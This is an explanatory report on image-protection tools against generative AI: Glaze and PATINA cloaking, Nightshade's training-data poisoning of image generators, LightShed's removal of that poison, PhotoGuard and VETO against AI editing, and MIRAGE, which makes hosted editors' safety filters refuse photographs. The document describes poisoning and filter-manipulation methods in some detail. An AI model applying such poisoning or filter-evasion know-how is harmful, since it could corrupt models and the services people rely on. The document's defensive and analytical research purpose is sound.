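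The pass mark on CSD, one of the study's two measures of style, is a score of 0.40. To set it, five raters looked at imitations sorted by score, and each chose the point where about half had lost the artist's style or were too distorted to use. The pass mark, called the 50% threshold, is the median of their choices, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.60. An artwork can therefore pass while close to half of the imitations are still usable.

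The researchers then applied the same method and strength to every artwork, as current tools do, and limited the average visible change to 0.15 on LPIPS. Of the 100 artworks used for scoring, 17.8% fell below the threshold on CSD. In the hardest quarter, which contained only 25 works, 48.4% did. With a stricter threshold, at which raters judged about 80% of the imitations useless, 34.5% of all the works fell below it, even with a higher limit on visible change.

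Chance in the training runs doesn't explain the differences. Scores varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated runs on the same artwork, and works that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. Kang and colleagues found that detailed texture made protection harder when no one tried to remove the cloak. The Glaze team found flat, smooth styles more exposed after a removal attempt, so the two findings don't conflict. Texture is only part of the explanation, since two artworks with similar texture and equally visible cloaks scored 0.95 and 0.02 under the same method.

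Hönig and colleagues had suggested that some artists seem well protected only because generators imitate them badly even without protection. The new study's score accounts for this by dividing by what the imitator would have gained from the unprotected picture, and large differences remained.

### What prediction adds

An artist could test a cloak by personalising a generator on the cloaked picture, but testing all 54 combinations this way would take as much computing time as about 72 personalisation runs. PATINA instead applies one short trial cloak and measures the artwork, the progress of the trial and how existing models respond to the result. It can estimate the score for every combination from these measurements because an artwork that is hard to cloak with one method tends to be hard to cloak with others. The program then chooses the weakest strength that it expects to reach the artist's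 chosen level. This takes a little over a quarter of the computing time of one personalisation run.

PATINA gave weaker cloaks to easy pictures and stronger ones to hard pictures. At the same average visibility as the uniform setting, the share of artworks below the threshold fell from 17.8% to 3.8%, and in the hardest quarter from 48.4% to 3.0%. PATINA needed about half as much visible change as the uniform setting to get 90% of the works past the threshold.

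These are large gains from existing methods, but they come from tests in which the imitator had only one picture, and imitators usually have more. When Kang and colleagues trained on portfolios of four or five works by the same artist, 14.8% of the portfolios fell below the threshold with PATINA, compared with 25.4% with a uniform setting, though this test used only 20 portfolios.

Purification, which removes the protective perturbation, is the bigger problem. PATINA handled ordinary JPEG compression well, predicting that fewer than 3% of artworks would fail at every available strength. But against the strongest removal method from Hönig and colleagues' study, even the best single protection method at the highest strength, 18/255, got only 54% of artworks past the threshold. When an image model regenerates the fine detail, most of the perturbation disappears, and changing the protection method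 or raising its strength doesn't restore it. The general-purpose image models in Pleimling and colleagues' study can do similar damage with less effort.

PATINA can still warn the artist. It flagged 48% of the artworks as likely to fail after strong purification whatever the setting. At full strength, 33% of the flagged works passed, compared with 74% of the others. An artist could respond to a warning by posting a smaller version of the picture or not posting it. Works without a warning aren't guaranteed to be protected, since about a quarter of them also failed.

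All three studies mainly tested versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022. Many recent generators are built differently, and some can take a reference picture as direct input, without personalisation. Kang and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to these generators. The published success rates may therefore be too high for an artist in late 2026, even against an imitator who doesn't try to remove the cloak.

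### What it costs the artist

Visible marks are the most obvious drawback of cloaking, but more than 92% of artists in the 2023 survey were willing to post work cloaked at the standard limit of 0.05. Almost a third would accept 0.2, where anyone can see the marks. Many already posted small or watermarked versions of their work, so a little extra texture seemed a minor loss. As with Nightshade, the marks show most on flat colours, which is a disadvantage for cartoonists.

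In the original tests, Glaze took 1.2 minutes to cloak a picture on a powerful graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that Glaze 2 was faster. But after the release, the team discovered that many artists work on phones and tablets and that few own a suitable graphics card. In August 2023 it opened WebGlaze, a free, invitation-only service that runs Glaze on rented servers and is funded by research grants.

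False confidence, which Radiya-Dixit and colleagues feared with face cloaks, is harder to measure and could do more harm. In the 2023 survey, over 95% of the artists posted work online, and 53% of those expected to post less or take work down because of AI. If Glaze persuades one of them to keep posting, her work can keep attracting commissions, but if the cloak fails, an imitator gets pictures he wouldn't otherwise have had. For an artist who would have posted everything anyway, the only harm from a weak cloak is some lost time and a few visible marks on her work. The two research teams disagree partly about which kind of artist is more common, which neither has measured.

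The Glaze Project warns users that Glaze is not permanent and does little or nothing for styles that generators already know, such as impressionism, Van Gogh and popular kinds of anime. These warnings are much more cautious than the 2023 paper, which reported a 93.3% success rate for historical artists. The project keeps the program's code secret to make countermeasures harder to design, which also makes the tool harder for outsiders to check. Hönig and colleagues had to test the finished Windows program without seeing how it worked, but still got around it.

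### Could the law forbid stripping a cloak?

A law against removing cloaks might protect them if technology can't. Copyright law already has similar rules against removing digital locks, such as the encryption on films. Neither the American nor the European rules mention cloaks, so whether they cover removing one depends on how a court would read their more general wording.

In the United States, section 1201 of the Copyright Act forbids circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access to a work". The law's definition of circumvention includes removing or impairing such a measure, which fits stripping a cloak well. It is harder to show that a cloak controls access, because anyone can open, view and save a cloaked picture. An artist's lawyer could argue that the cloak controls a model's access to the real style, but that argument looks weak because American copyright protects particular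 works, not style as such.

Section 1201 also covers measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, including the right to make copies. For these measures, it bans supplying circumvention tools but not circumvention itself. The ban covers tools that are designed or marketed mainly for circumvention, or that have little other commercial use. It might apply to a program sold as a Glaze remover, but almost certainly not to the general image tools that defeated Glaze in Hönig and colleagues' tests.

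The European Union's 2001 copyright directive gives artists a better chance. It protects technology designed to prevent or restrict uses of a work that the rightholder hasn't authorised, and it mentions transforming the work as one way to do this. The technology must also be effective. Breakable measures must be able to qualify, since otherwise there would be no circumvention to punish, but an imitator could point out that Glaze 1.1.1 often failed against people who hadn't tried to remove it.

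The artist would also need a right to forbid the training. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. A perturbation that viewers aren't supposed to notice is a poor way to make that reservation, so an artist who wants to rely on European law should state it separately, in machine-readable form. Even then, she would have to find the imitator, who may be an anonymous account on a model-sharing site, and show that he removed the cloak knowingly and didn't just resize his training pictures.

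## Poisoning image generators (Nightshade)

Nightshade is a free program that alters pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong meaning for a word. After training on enough poisoned pictures of dogs, a generator might produce a cat when someone asks for a dog. The program targets companies that train models on other people's pictures without permission. A University of Chicago team described the method in October 2023 and released the program in January 2024. The same team had already made Glaze, which protects an individual artist's style from imitators. MediaNama reported that the developers recommend Glaze for every picture an artist posts and treat Nightshade as an optional extra.

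The idea came partly from Karla Ortiz, an artist who sued several image generator companies in January 2023. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* describes a public discussion at which Ben Zhao offered artists his laboratory's help. He suggested, among other things, a tool to track how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist could claim a share of the profits. Ortiz wanted a generator to produce bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt.

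### Few pictures for each word

Companies train image generators on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures. When the Nightshade paper came out, people generally expected that a few hundred bad pictures would have little effect on such a model and that poisoning it would take millions.

An image generator learns what a dragon looks like mainly from pictures whose captions mention dragons, which are a small fraction of its training data. The Nightshade paper calls this concept sparsity. Shan and colleagues counted 22,833 different words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of 600 million captioned pictures from LAION-5B. More than 92% of those words each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the pictures, or fewer than 240,000. A picture captioned "puppy" also teaches a model something about dogs, but even counting related words, more than 92% of the words were each linked in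 meaning to fewer than 0.2% of the pictures. Someone who wants to corrupt one word therefore has to compete only with the pictures linked to it.

### A dog with an honest caption

The crudest way to poison the word "dog" is to post pictures of cats labeled as dogs. Security researchers call this a dirty-label attack. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) points out that the mismatch between picture and text makes such samples easier to detect and filter out. LAION's CLIP scoring step, for instance, would probably remove many of them.

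The caption of a Nightshade picture matches what people see. Suppose an artist draws a dog and captions it accurately. The program chooses a different concept, such as a cat, and uses an image model to generate a typical picture of one. It then calculates a perturbation that brings the encoder's numbers for the drawing close to those for the cat picture. Glaze uses the same method, but its target is another style.

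Anyone checking the result sees a dog and a caption about a dog. But the generator trains on the encoder's numbers, which are now closer to those for a cat. Each time it trains on the picture, it learns to associate the word "dog" a little more with cats. Generated images of cats work better as targets than randomly chosen cat photographs because they are all fairly typical. Photographs vary in pose, lighting and background, so the pictures based on them would shift the model in slightly different directions and partly cancel each other out.

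The method depends on the caption as well as the picture. If the artist's alt text reads "commission for Sam", the drawing teaches the generator little about dogs, whether or not it is poisoned. Developers can also replace the original alt text with captions written by another model. If that model mistakes the dog for a cat, its caption will match the image's altered features, and the poison will be mostly harmless. The poison still works if the model correctly identifies the dog. According to *The Alignment Illusion*, some later research poisons the captioning models instead.

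### What the laboratory tests found

Shan and colleagues tested four generators. They trained one from scratch on a million captioned pictures. They took three that were already trained, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), then the newest Stable Diffusion model, and trained them further on 100,000 pictures with poisoned ones mixed in. They then prompted each generator for the poisoned concept, and a classifier and human raters judged the resulting images.

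Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to control what SDXL drew for one word, though some words took more. The Actuaries Institute's *Untrainable* recounts the paper's best-known example, in which about 50 pictures visibly distorted the model's images of dogs and about 300 turned them into something closer to cats. "Dog" may have taken more because it is a common word.

The damage also spread to related words. Poisoning "dog" affected "puppy", "husky" and "wolf", and poisoning "fantasy art" affected "dragon". Generators represent related ideas with similar numbers, so changing one idea also changes those related to it. A company therefore can't fix the problem just by blocking the poisoned word or retraining the model on it.

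Poisoning many words at once had the most dramatic effect. After about 250 attacks on SDXL, each on a different word, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures for any prompt, even unpoisoned ones. But if each attack used 100 pictures, the total was 25,000 poisoned pictures, a quarter as many as the 100,000 clean ones in that round of training. No group of artists is likely to supply anything close to that share of a large company's training data.

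### How many pictures would a real model need?

The figure of 100 poisoned pictures is often quoted without the size of the training run. In a run of 100,000 pictures, a word that appears in 0.04% of captions comes with 40 clean pictures, so 100 poisoned ones would outnumber them. The result still isn't trivial, since the poison had to override what SDXL had learned from its much larger original training. But it comes from updating a finished model on a fairly small set of new pictures, so it doesn't show that 100 pictures would matter to a company training a model from scratch on billions.

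In another of the paper's tests, which used a generator trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in line with the amount of clean data, at about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. For a word with 240,000 clean pictures, that would be 4,800. In a collection the size of LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion pictures, a word with the same 0.04% share would have about 2.3 million clean pictures and need roughly 47,000 poisoned ones. These estimates are extrapolated from a small model and could be well off in either direction.

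If a million poisoned pictures reached such a collection, spread evenly over 22,833 words, there would be 44 per word, about a thousandth of what's needed. If they targeted only 20 words, each would get 50,000, which might be enough. So coordination probably matters more than the number of people who install the program, and artists who each poison whatever they have just drawn are not coordinating. The Nightshade paper describes a hypothetical case in which Disney poisons its pictures of Cinderella and agrees with other companies on who should poison "mermaid".

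Rare words are much easier targets. If an artist's name appears in the captions of 2,000 pictures, poisoning 2% of them means altering only 40, and most of the 2,000 may be her own work. Ortiz's bananas are a more realistic goal than a generator that can't draw dogs, but they would do less harm to the company because few customers would notice.

### Hot sauce in the office fridge

Nightshade's developers want to make unlicensed pictures more expensive to use than licensed ones. The Week's *Nightshade* quotes Zhao comparing the tool to putting hot sauce in your lunch so nobody steals it from the office fridge.

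The comparison only works if the thief can't tell which lunches contain hot sauce. Shawn Shan, the doctoral student who led the work, told The Markup (2023) that the team had designed the poison to make it "very hard to separate" bad data from good on artists' websites. The news site Mashable, quoted in The Week, predicted that companies would find large-scale poisoning incredibly difficult to fix because they would have to identify and remove each poisoned picture individually.

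Two years later, other researchers automated that job. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, presented a program that recognises poisoned pictures and removes the poison. It exploits the fact that Nightshade is free for anyone to download, which means that anyone can also produce as many pairs of clean and poisoned pictures as they like. The University of Cambridge, where Hanna Foerster is a doctoral student, describes a process in three steps:

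1. LightShed detects whether someone has altered a picture with a known poisoning tool.
2. It works out what the perturbation looks like, using what it has learned from publicly available poisoned examples.
3. It removes the perturbation, leaving a picture close to the original.

The perturbations differ from picture to picture, but the same procedure produces them all, and Foerster and colleagues found consistent patterns in them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains this in terms of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a pattern is. Protective perturbations tend to be more regular than the pictures themselves, so a network can learn to pick them out regardless of what the picture shows.

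In the tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. If that rate held outside the laboratory, it would miss about 200 of every million poisoned pictures. Those 200, spread over many of the words used in prompts, would have no noticeable effect on a large model.

A company could skip the third step and throw away every flagged picture, since a million pictures are less than 0.02% of a collection like LAION-5B. That would suit an artist who only wanted to stay out of the training set, but it wouldn't do much for the aim of Nightshade's developers, because running a trained detector should cost very little per picture. If the company instead cleans the pictures and trains on them, the artist's work ends up in the training set without payment.

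### What LightShed leaves open

LightShed recognises poison from known tools, so a sufficiently different version of Nightshade might get past it for a while. The LightShed paper reports that a single trained model can recognise several kinds of poison, which suggests that small changes wouldn't be enough. A company could also retrain the detector on any new version. As with face cloaks, pictures that a crawler has already copied would keep the old poison.

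The results also don't show that any AI company uses LightShed. Its code is available only on request and for research. A company with competent engineers could presumably build a similar tool from the published paper, but whether any has done so isn't public.

General image models may offer another way to remove poison. In a study by Pleimling and colleagues, people clearly preferred pictures cleaned by general models to those cleaned by LightShed. That comparison used pictures protected with Mist, a tool for preventing style imitation, and the study didn't test Nightshade. Redrawing every picture in a large training set with a big image model would also cost far more than running a small detector. LightShed looks more practical for a company worried about Nightshade, while a lone imitator with twenty pictures can afford either method.

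The LightShed team presents its work as a warning to artists. In Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, team member Phillip Rieger said the team had told the tools' makers about the weaknesses, and that people "shouldn't trust blindly" in such tools. Another member, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, called the work a chance to "co-evolve defenses" with other scientists and artists.

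Shan replied in MIT Technology Review in July 2025 that Nightshade's website had already warned that the tool wasn't future-proof, and that most artists understood it to be a temporary solution. He still considered it a worthwhile deterrent, because each obstacle makes it a little more attractive for companies to work with artists. That is a reasonable defence of obstacles in general, but a deterrent has to burden the companies, and a detector this accurate makes the burden very small.

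The Chicago team doesn't seem to have released a new version of Nightshade in response to LightShed. In autumn 2026, the front page of the University of Chicago's *Glaze and Nightshade* site advertised Glaze 2.2, which supports newer graphics cards, and the changes made in Glaze 2.1 to counter an earlier attack. It didn't announce a new version of Nightshade or a fix for LightShed.

A fix would be hard to design. To escape a detector that looks for regular patterns, the poison would need to be much more random, and Fast Company Middle East reported that this could make the picture unrecognisable to people. Foerster said that her team had considered stronger perturbations but couldn't guarantee that nobody would break them in some other way. Pleimling and colleagues tried to make two other protection schemes harder to remove by including their own removal model in the calculation of the perturbation,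 but the model still removed the result easily. They think changing the broad, slowly varying parts of a picture may be more promising than changing its fine detail. A watermarking scheme that does this held up better against their method, but it failed against even simpler changes to the picture.

### Downloads and damage

In 2024, Fu, writing for the University of Chicago's computer science department, reported 3.75 million downloads of Glaze alone. Glaze and Nightshade together had reached 8.8 million downloads by June 2025, according to the project page for LightShed, but that total isn't broken down by tool. It may also include several downloads by the same person, since artists who keep Glaze up to date download it again with each new version.

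Downloading Nightshade is also only the first of several steps needed to damage a model. The artist has to run the program and post the result with a caption that names the subject. The picture then has to get through crawling, filtering and training with its poison intact, but many artists who dislike AI companies also try to keep crawlers out. Nobody appears to have published how many pictures get through these steps. A detector like LightShed could at least count the poisoned pictures in a public collection, which anyone can inspect.

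Any effect would also be slow, because Nightshade works only on pictures that crawlers have yet to collect, as Shan confirmed to The Markup. The Actuaries Institute calls the method "still untested in the real world" and says that widespread effects might take years of retraining. It adds that the harm to artists may be irreversible by then.

Almost three years after Nightshade's release, there is no public evidence that it has damaged a commercial image generator. *Creators' hero unveils ethical tech venture in fight to preserve human creativity* (Lovelace, 2026) is sympathetic to Zhao's work and credits his laboratory with pioneering such tools, but names no generator that they have harmed. The article mainly reports that in April 2026 Zhao launched ETCH, a non-profit organisation whose first product detects AI-generated music. Zhao said that companies had approached the team about licensing,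 but he meant licensing the team's tools, not artists' pictures.

The lack of reported damage is weak evidence that Nightshade has done none. Companies rarely publish their training data, and one whose new model drew cats when asked for dogs would have every reason to return to an earlier copy, remove the bad pictures and say nothing. Large and lasting damage would be much harder to hide, because millions of customers would see it in their own pictures. Nightshade has quite possibly cost some companies small amounts of money without anyone outside knowing, but almost certainly no major generator has visibly broken down as models did in the laboratory tests.

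## Cloaking photographs against AI editing (PhotoGuard and VETO)

Anyone with an AI image editor can use one photograph of a person to put them in a scene that never happened. Someone might download a picture of a colleague at a barbecue and ask for an image of him lying drunk in a doorway. This takes only one photograph and no extra training, whereas imitating an artist's style usually takes a set of pictures and some extra training. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) note in *VETO* that people already use such fakes for harassment and blackmail. A company that runs an editor on its own servers can refuse the request, but anyone with suitable hardware can download an open editor and run it privately, with no filter or watermark.

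Several research teams have tried to protect photographs by adding a perturbation that spoils AI edits. The best-known early tool is PhotoGuard, from 2023, and VETO is a recent attempt to protect against newer editors.

### PhotoGuard

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues at MIT designed PhotoGuard to work against Stable Diffusion 1.5 (*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, 2023). To edit a photograph, that model starts from a noisy version of the list of numbers that represents the picture, rather than from pure noise. The user can also mark an area to keep, such as a face, and let the model repaint the rest.

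PhotoGuard has two methods. Write x for the photograph, δ for the perturbation, E for the encoder that produces the list, f for the whole editor and t for a plain grey picture. The first method looks for a small δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖²,

so that the editor starts from something close to a grey rectangle. The second minimises

‖f(x + δ) − t‖²,

so that the finished edit itself comes out grey.

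The team's main example was a photograph of two men watching tennis, which the editor had to turn into a wedding picture. With the first method, the men still ended up in wedding suits, but the picture had visible flaws. With the second, the suits disappeared as well. The second method needs far more memory because it has to trace the effect of each pixel through the whole editing process. The full trace didn't fit on the team's largest graphics card, so they traced only a few of the steps.

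They compared 60 edits of protected photographs with the same edits of unprotected ones, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. Random noise of the same strength gave 0.75, the first method 0.58 and the second 0.50. For each photograph, the team found starting noise that gave a realistic edit of the unprotected version and reused it on the protected one. Reusing the noise isolates the effect of the cloak, but a real attacker can keep trying with different starting noise.

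Salman and colleagues acknowledged that cropping, rotating or filtering a photograph might disable the cloak, and that it might not work on later editing models. They proposed that developers supply the cloaks and train each new model to remain vulnerable to older cloaks, in effect planting a helpful backdoor. That could work for companies that agree to it, but an attacker can choose a model from a developer that didn't.

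### Protection that backfires

In *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025), Tang, Ayambem and colleagues at Lehigh University reported that cloaks sometimes help the person doing the editing. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit pictures from a collection of more than 8,000, with and without PhotoGuard, and used software to score how well each result matched the instruction. The edit of the protected picture matched at least as well as the edit of the unprotected one in 54% to 68% of cases, depending on the scoring method and the kind of instruction. The figure was 68% to 78% when the task was to repaint a photograph in a famous art style, and 54% to 57% for artworks protected with Mist or Glaze.

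A cloak with no effect would score about 50% on this measure, so the results for Mist and Glaze show little more than that those cloaks failed to disrupt the edit. The PhotoGuard results for art styles are harder to explain this way. Tang and colleagues attribute them to the editor, which replaces noisy areas with new content based on the text and leaves clean areas largely alone. A perturbation makes the picture's list of numbers noisier, which gives the text more influence. Ordinary random noise had a similar effect, which supports their explanation.

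Salman and colleagues had found the opposite, that protection made edits match the instruction less well. But they measured only 60 edits and used their second method, which they had designed to cancel the text's influence. They expected the first method to leave that influence in place.

The Lehigh scores also don't measure whether the person in the photograph is still recognisable, which matters most to her. One test instruction replaced a young girl entering a cabin with two cats on a couch, and an edit that followed it perfectly would do the girl no harm. In a follow-up, *PREEMPT*, two members of the team, Tang and Bharati (2026), measured how much of the original survived an edit, using facial identity for portraits and comparable measures for artworks and objects. On another older editor, edits of unprotected pictures scored 0.73 on average, and edits of pictures protected with PhotoGuard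 scored 0.45. The two findings are consistent, since a cloaked picture contributes less to the result and the instruction contributes more. Cloaking is some help to people who don't want their faces in a fake, but it doesn't help photographers who want to stop others from making good pictures out of their work.

### Why newer editors weakened PhotoGuard

Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts an edit from the photograph's list of numbers, so a cloak that corrupts those numbers corrupts the starting point. FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, the two editors in the VETO study, start from pure noise instead. They keep the photograph as a reference and repeatedly draw details from it as the new picture takes shape, which lets them move a person into a completely different scene. PhotoGuard changes how the editor encodes the photograph, but it doesn't directly target this repeated retrieval.

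Grebe and colleagues rebuilt PhotoGuard's first method for both editors, but the second was too computationally demanding to run on models of this size. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, FLUX.2 still succeeded in 39% of edits that put the subject in a new scene, compared with 83% for unprotected pictures. Raising the limit to 12/255 reduced this to 6% but made the perturbation much more visible. On FIBO-Edit, 28% of new-scene edits succeeded even at a limit of 32/255, compared with 49% without protection.

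### How VETO scatters attention

FLUX.2 cuts the photograph, the instruction and the unfinished output into small pieces. For each piece, it calculates weights over all the pieces, called attention, which add up to 1. It then mixes in information from each piece according to its weight. If one piece of the output is going to be a left eye, most of its weight on the photograph should fall on the piece that shows the left eye.

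Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. For weights a₁, a₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ.

Suppose the photograph has only four pieces, showing an eye, an ear, a shirt and a fence, and all the attention goes to them. Weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17. Equal weights of 0.25 give 1.39, the highest possible with four pieces, and the editor then has to draw the eye from an equal mixture of all four.

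VETO looks for the perturbation that makes

H(output → photograph) + H(photograph → output)

as large as possible. The second term is there because the pieces of the photograph also take in information from the output. In practice the weights on the photograph add up to less than 1, since the instruction and the output get some of the attention too. The sum therefore grows in two ways, when the attention on the photograph is more even and when there is more of it. VETO ends up drawing more attention to the photograph while making that attention useless.

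A rival tool called DeContext tries to reduce the editing model's attention to the photograph, but the remaining attention can stay on the most informative pieces. When Grebe and colleagues replaced VETO's objective with this one, the share of successful edits rose by 5 percentage points on FLUX.2 and 19 on FIBO-Edit.

The owner can't know what somebody will later ask the editor to do, so VETO calculates the cloak with an empty instruction. It uses a noisy copy of the photograph in place of the unfinished output.

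### The 300 tasks

To test the cloaks, the VETO team built a benchmark of 300 editing tasks. A third are harmless, a third would damage someone's reputation and a third add graphic violence. Half of the tasks change something within the original scene, and the other half move the subject to a new one. All the people pictured are computer-generated, so the study made no fakes of real people.

An edit counted as successful only if it followed the instruction, kept the subject's identity, changed nothing else important and had no major visible flaws. The table shows the success rates as judged by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each tool was run at the strength that best balanced protection against visible change.

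| Editor and type of edit | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | VETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, new scene | 83% | 6% | 6% |
| FLUX.2, same scene | 79% | 18% | 1% |
| FIBO-Edit, new scene | 49% | 28% | 15% |
| FIBO-Edit, same scene | 67% | 35% | 5% |

The two tools tied on new scenes with FLUX.2, but PhotoGuard's changes were about four times as visible there on LPIPS, the score Glaze also uses. Human raters largely agreed with Gemini. The share of edits they accepted on those tasks fell from 89% to 7% with VETO. They were more lenient on FIBO-Edit, accepting 13% of same-scene edits of VETO pictures.

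The strict definition of success, which counts a flawed picture as a failed edit, doesn't seem to overstate VETO's protection much, even though a bully may be content with such a picture. Five people looked more closely at a sample of 30 tasks, and 95% of their ratings of VETO pictures edited with FLUX.2 were for problems worse than visible flaws, such as a missing edit or a changed identity, compared with 84% for FIBO-Edit. Repeated attempts didn't help the attacker much either. With five tries at each of the 300 tasks, the share with at least one success on FLUX.2 rose from 3.3% to 7.3%. In a smaller test on 40 real photographs, VETO cut successful edits from 75% to 2.5%.

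### What the low figures depend on

VETO needs the editor's weights, the numbers set during training, to calculate how each pixel affects attention. A photograph's owner can get the weights of an open editor such as FLUX.2 but not those of GPT-Image or Gemini, and nobody has the weights of an editor that doesn't exist yet. A photograph posted today therefore has the same problem as one cloaked with Fawkes, because the attacker can choose an editor later.

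The cloaks still worked after small changes to the editor. The team calculated them on a compressed version of FLUX.2, then tested them on the full model, a faster version, one with an added art style and a much smaller version. The success rates of edits fell from between 67% and 77% to between 1% and 6%. The cloaks transferred well, but all four versions belong to the same family. To cover FIBO-Edit as well, the team calculated a cloak against both editors together. This reduced the success rate to 2% on FLUX.2 and 8% on FIBO-Edit, but the perturbation was about five times as visible as the one for FLUX.2 alone.

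Ordinary image processing is a much bigger problem. The next table shows FLUX.2's success rate on protected pictures as a percentage of its rate on unprotected pictures processed the same way. A figure of 100% means the cloak had no effect. The sturdier version accounts for cropping, resizing, rotation and compression when calculating the cloak.

| Processing before the edit | VETO, limit 4 | Sturdier VETO, limit 8 | Sturdier VETO, limit 16 |
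|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Cropping | 96% | 30% | 10% |
| Resizing | 93% | 9% | 2% |
| JPEG compression | 99% | 49% | 10% |
| Compression, then resizing | 102% | 55% | 16% |
| Purification | 98% | 94% | 53% |
| Visible change (LPIPS) | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

The left-hand column shows the setting that produced the fall from 83% to 6%. At that setting, one round of JPEG compression removes practically all the protection, so the cloak could be useless once a social media site processes the upload. A screenshot would probably have the same effect. The sturdier version survives compression far better, but at a limit of 16 it scores 0.42 for visible change, about twice the level at which Glaze's marks are obvious to anyone. Grebe and colleagues suggest that owners accept more distortion for sensitive pictures, which seems reasonable for a few photographs but hardly for a whole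 holiday album.

VETO is also not yet a tool for ordinary people. Cloaking a small picture took 70 seconds on a data-centre graphics card and used about 34 gigabytes of the card's memory, more than most home computers have. For most people to use it, someone would have to run it as a service, as the Glaze team does with WebGlaze, and users would have to trust that service with their unprotected photographs.

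As with Fawkes, anyone who has a single unprotected photograph of the same person can get around even a perfect cloak. A cloak also cannot stop an AI editor from generating what it can draw from text alone, which may include the faces of celebrities.

### Removing cloaks with general image models

In February 2026, Pleimling and colleagues tested a different threat, in which a general image model removes a photograph's protection before anyone edits it. They tested six protection schemes, but not PhotoGuard or VETO. Three are watermarks, which identify a picture without preventing its misuse. A fourth, SIREN, leaves a trace in models that train on protected pictures. The fifth, Mist, is the tool against style imitation and accounts for three of the eight case studies. Only the sixth, UnGANable, protects faces against manipulation, and it was designed for an older type of image generator.

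UnGANable stops a generator from reconstructing a recognisable copy of a face, which is the first step in altering it. In the test, none of the reconstructions from protected pictures matched the right person. When a general model from 2022 cleaned the pictures first, 63% matched, and the best newer open model raised that to 78%. Blurring the pictures also gave 63%, so UnGANable was a weak scheme to begin with.

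The advantage of more capable models was mainly a gap between the oldest model and the rest. Cleaning with the 2022 model reduced detection of one watermark from 100% to 88%, while three newer open models reduced it to between 0% and 26%. For SIREN, detection after cleaning was 15% with the 2022 model and between 0% and 2% with the newer ones. The three newer models did not rank consistently, and the one that did best on both of these schemes did worst on faces. A commercial OpenAI model, which the team tried on pictures where the best open models had failed, removed still more.

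The team tried to strengthen two schemes, UnGANable and SIREN, by including a removal model in the calculation. For UnGANable, they used 17 pictures whose protection they had already removed once, and the new cloaks survived on only 17% of them, or about three pictures. The score being optimized stopped rising after four rounds, apparently because the cleaning step kept disrupting the search. The same approach failed completely with SIREN, where detection fell from 99% to zero after cleaning. These attempts show that the obvious fix doesn't work for these two schemes, but they don't rule out other fixes.

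### Different tools and different opponents

VETO stopped nearly all edits in one 2026 study, while general models stripped most protections in the other, by Pleimling and colleagues. The results don't conflict, because the studies assumed different attackers. In VETO's main tests, the attacker loads the photograph exactly as the owner saved it into an editor the owner had planned for. In the tests by Pleimling and colleagues, the attacker suspects a cloak and cleans the picture first. Neither team tested its method against the other's.

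The purification row in the table above is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Grebe and colleagues used a specialised cleaning method that removed nearly all of VETO's protection at the two lower limits and about half at the highest. A capable general model might well do the same, but nobody has published that test. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a cloak should still work when the attacker both cleans the picture and uses a different editor from the one the cloak was designed against. VETO's published tests don't include that combination.

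In the one test of cleaning a newer cloak with a general model, the cloak partly survived. In *MIRAGE*, Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to protect photographs from hosted editors, whose weights are secret. They found that PhotoGuard cloaks designed against a small open editor spoiled that editor's output but did almost nothing against GPT-Image, Gemini or Grok. Their own tool, MIRAGE, targets the safety filter in front of the editor. The filter misclassifies the photograph as forbidden material, and the service refuses to edit it whatever the instruction. This worked more than 88% of the time on all three services. When they cleaned the cloaked pictures with an open image model, using a procedure adapted from Pleimling and colleagues, GPT-Image still refused to edit about 56% of them.

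MIRAGE has the opposite weakness to VETO. It depends on a filter that the company can change without notice, and it does nothing against someone who edits the photograph with an open model at home. It could also cause trouble for the photograph's owner if the site where she posts it uses a similar filter to check uploads.

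## Clothing and disguises against surveillance cameras

Adversarial clothing carries a pattern that makes camera software miss or misread the person wearing it. People have also tried face paint, goggles and hats with built-in lights. Wearers can change a disguise that stops working, which is one advantage over cloaking a photograph before posting it. But the disguise has to work despite movement and weather, and against a camera the wearer knows nothing about.

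### Finding a person, recognising a face, reading a plate

A street camera may feed several programs. A person detector only finds people, while a face recognition system is used to identify them. A plate reader turns number plates into text, which it can check against a list of stolen cars. Each program depends on a different part of the picture, so a disguise that works against one usually doesn't work against the others.

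The Italian fashion company Cap_able sells clothes that many news outlets said make people invisible to face recognition. Cap_able had tested the clothes with YOLO, a family of object detectors that can find people but can't identify them. NtechLab, a face recognition developer, then ran its own software on Cap_able's demonstration video and said it detected every face, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. NtechLab was defending its product and chose the test itself, but its result is unsurprising because a jumper doesn't cover the face.

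The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* reported similarly mixed results. A journalist set up a home security camera to alert her whenever it detected a human, then walked past it in each product. All the garments from two makers, AntiAI Clothing and Yelo Pomelo, prevented the alert, but they failed against a program that recognises body poses. Reflectacles, glasses that block or reflect infrared light, didn't prevent the alert but did stop her iPhone from recognising her. The products she looked at cost from $8 for a mask to $770 for Cap_able's most expensive garment.

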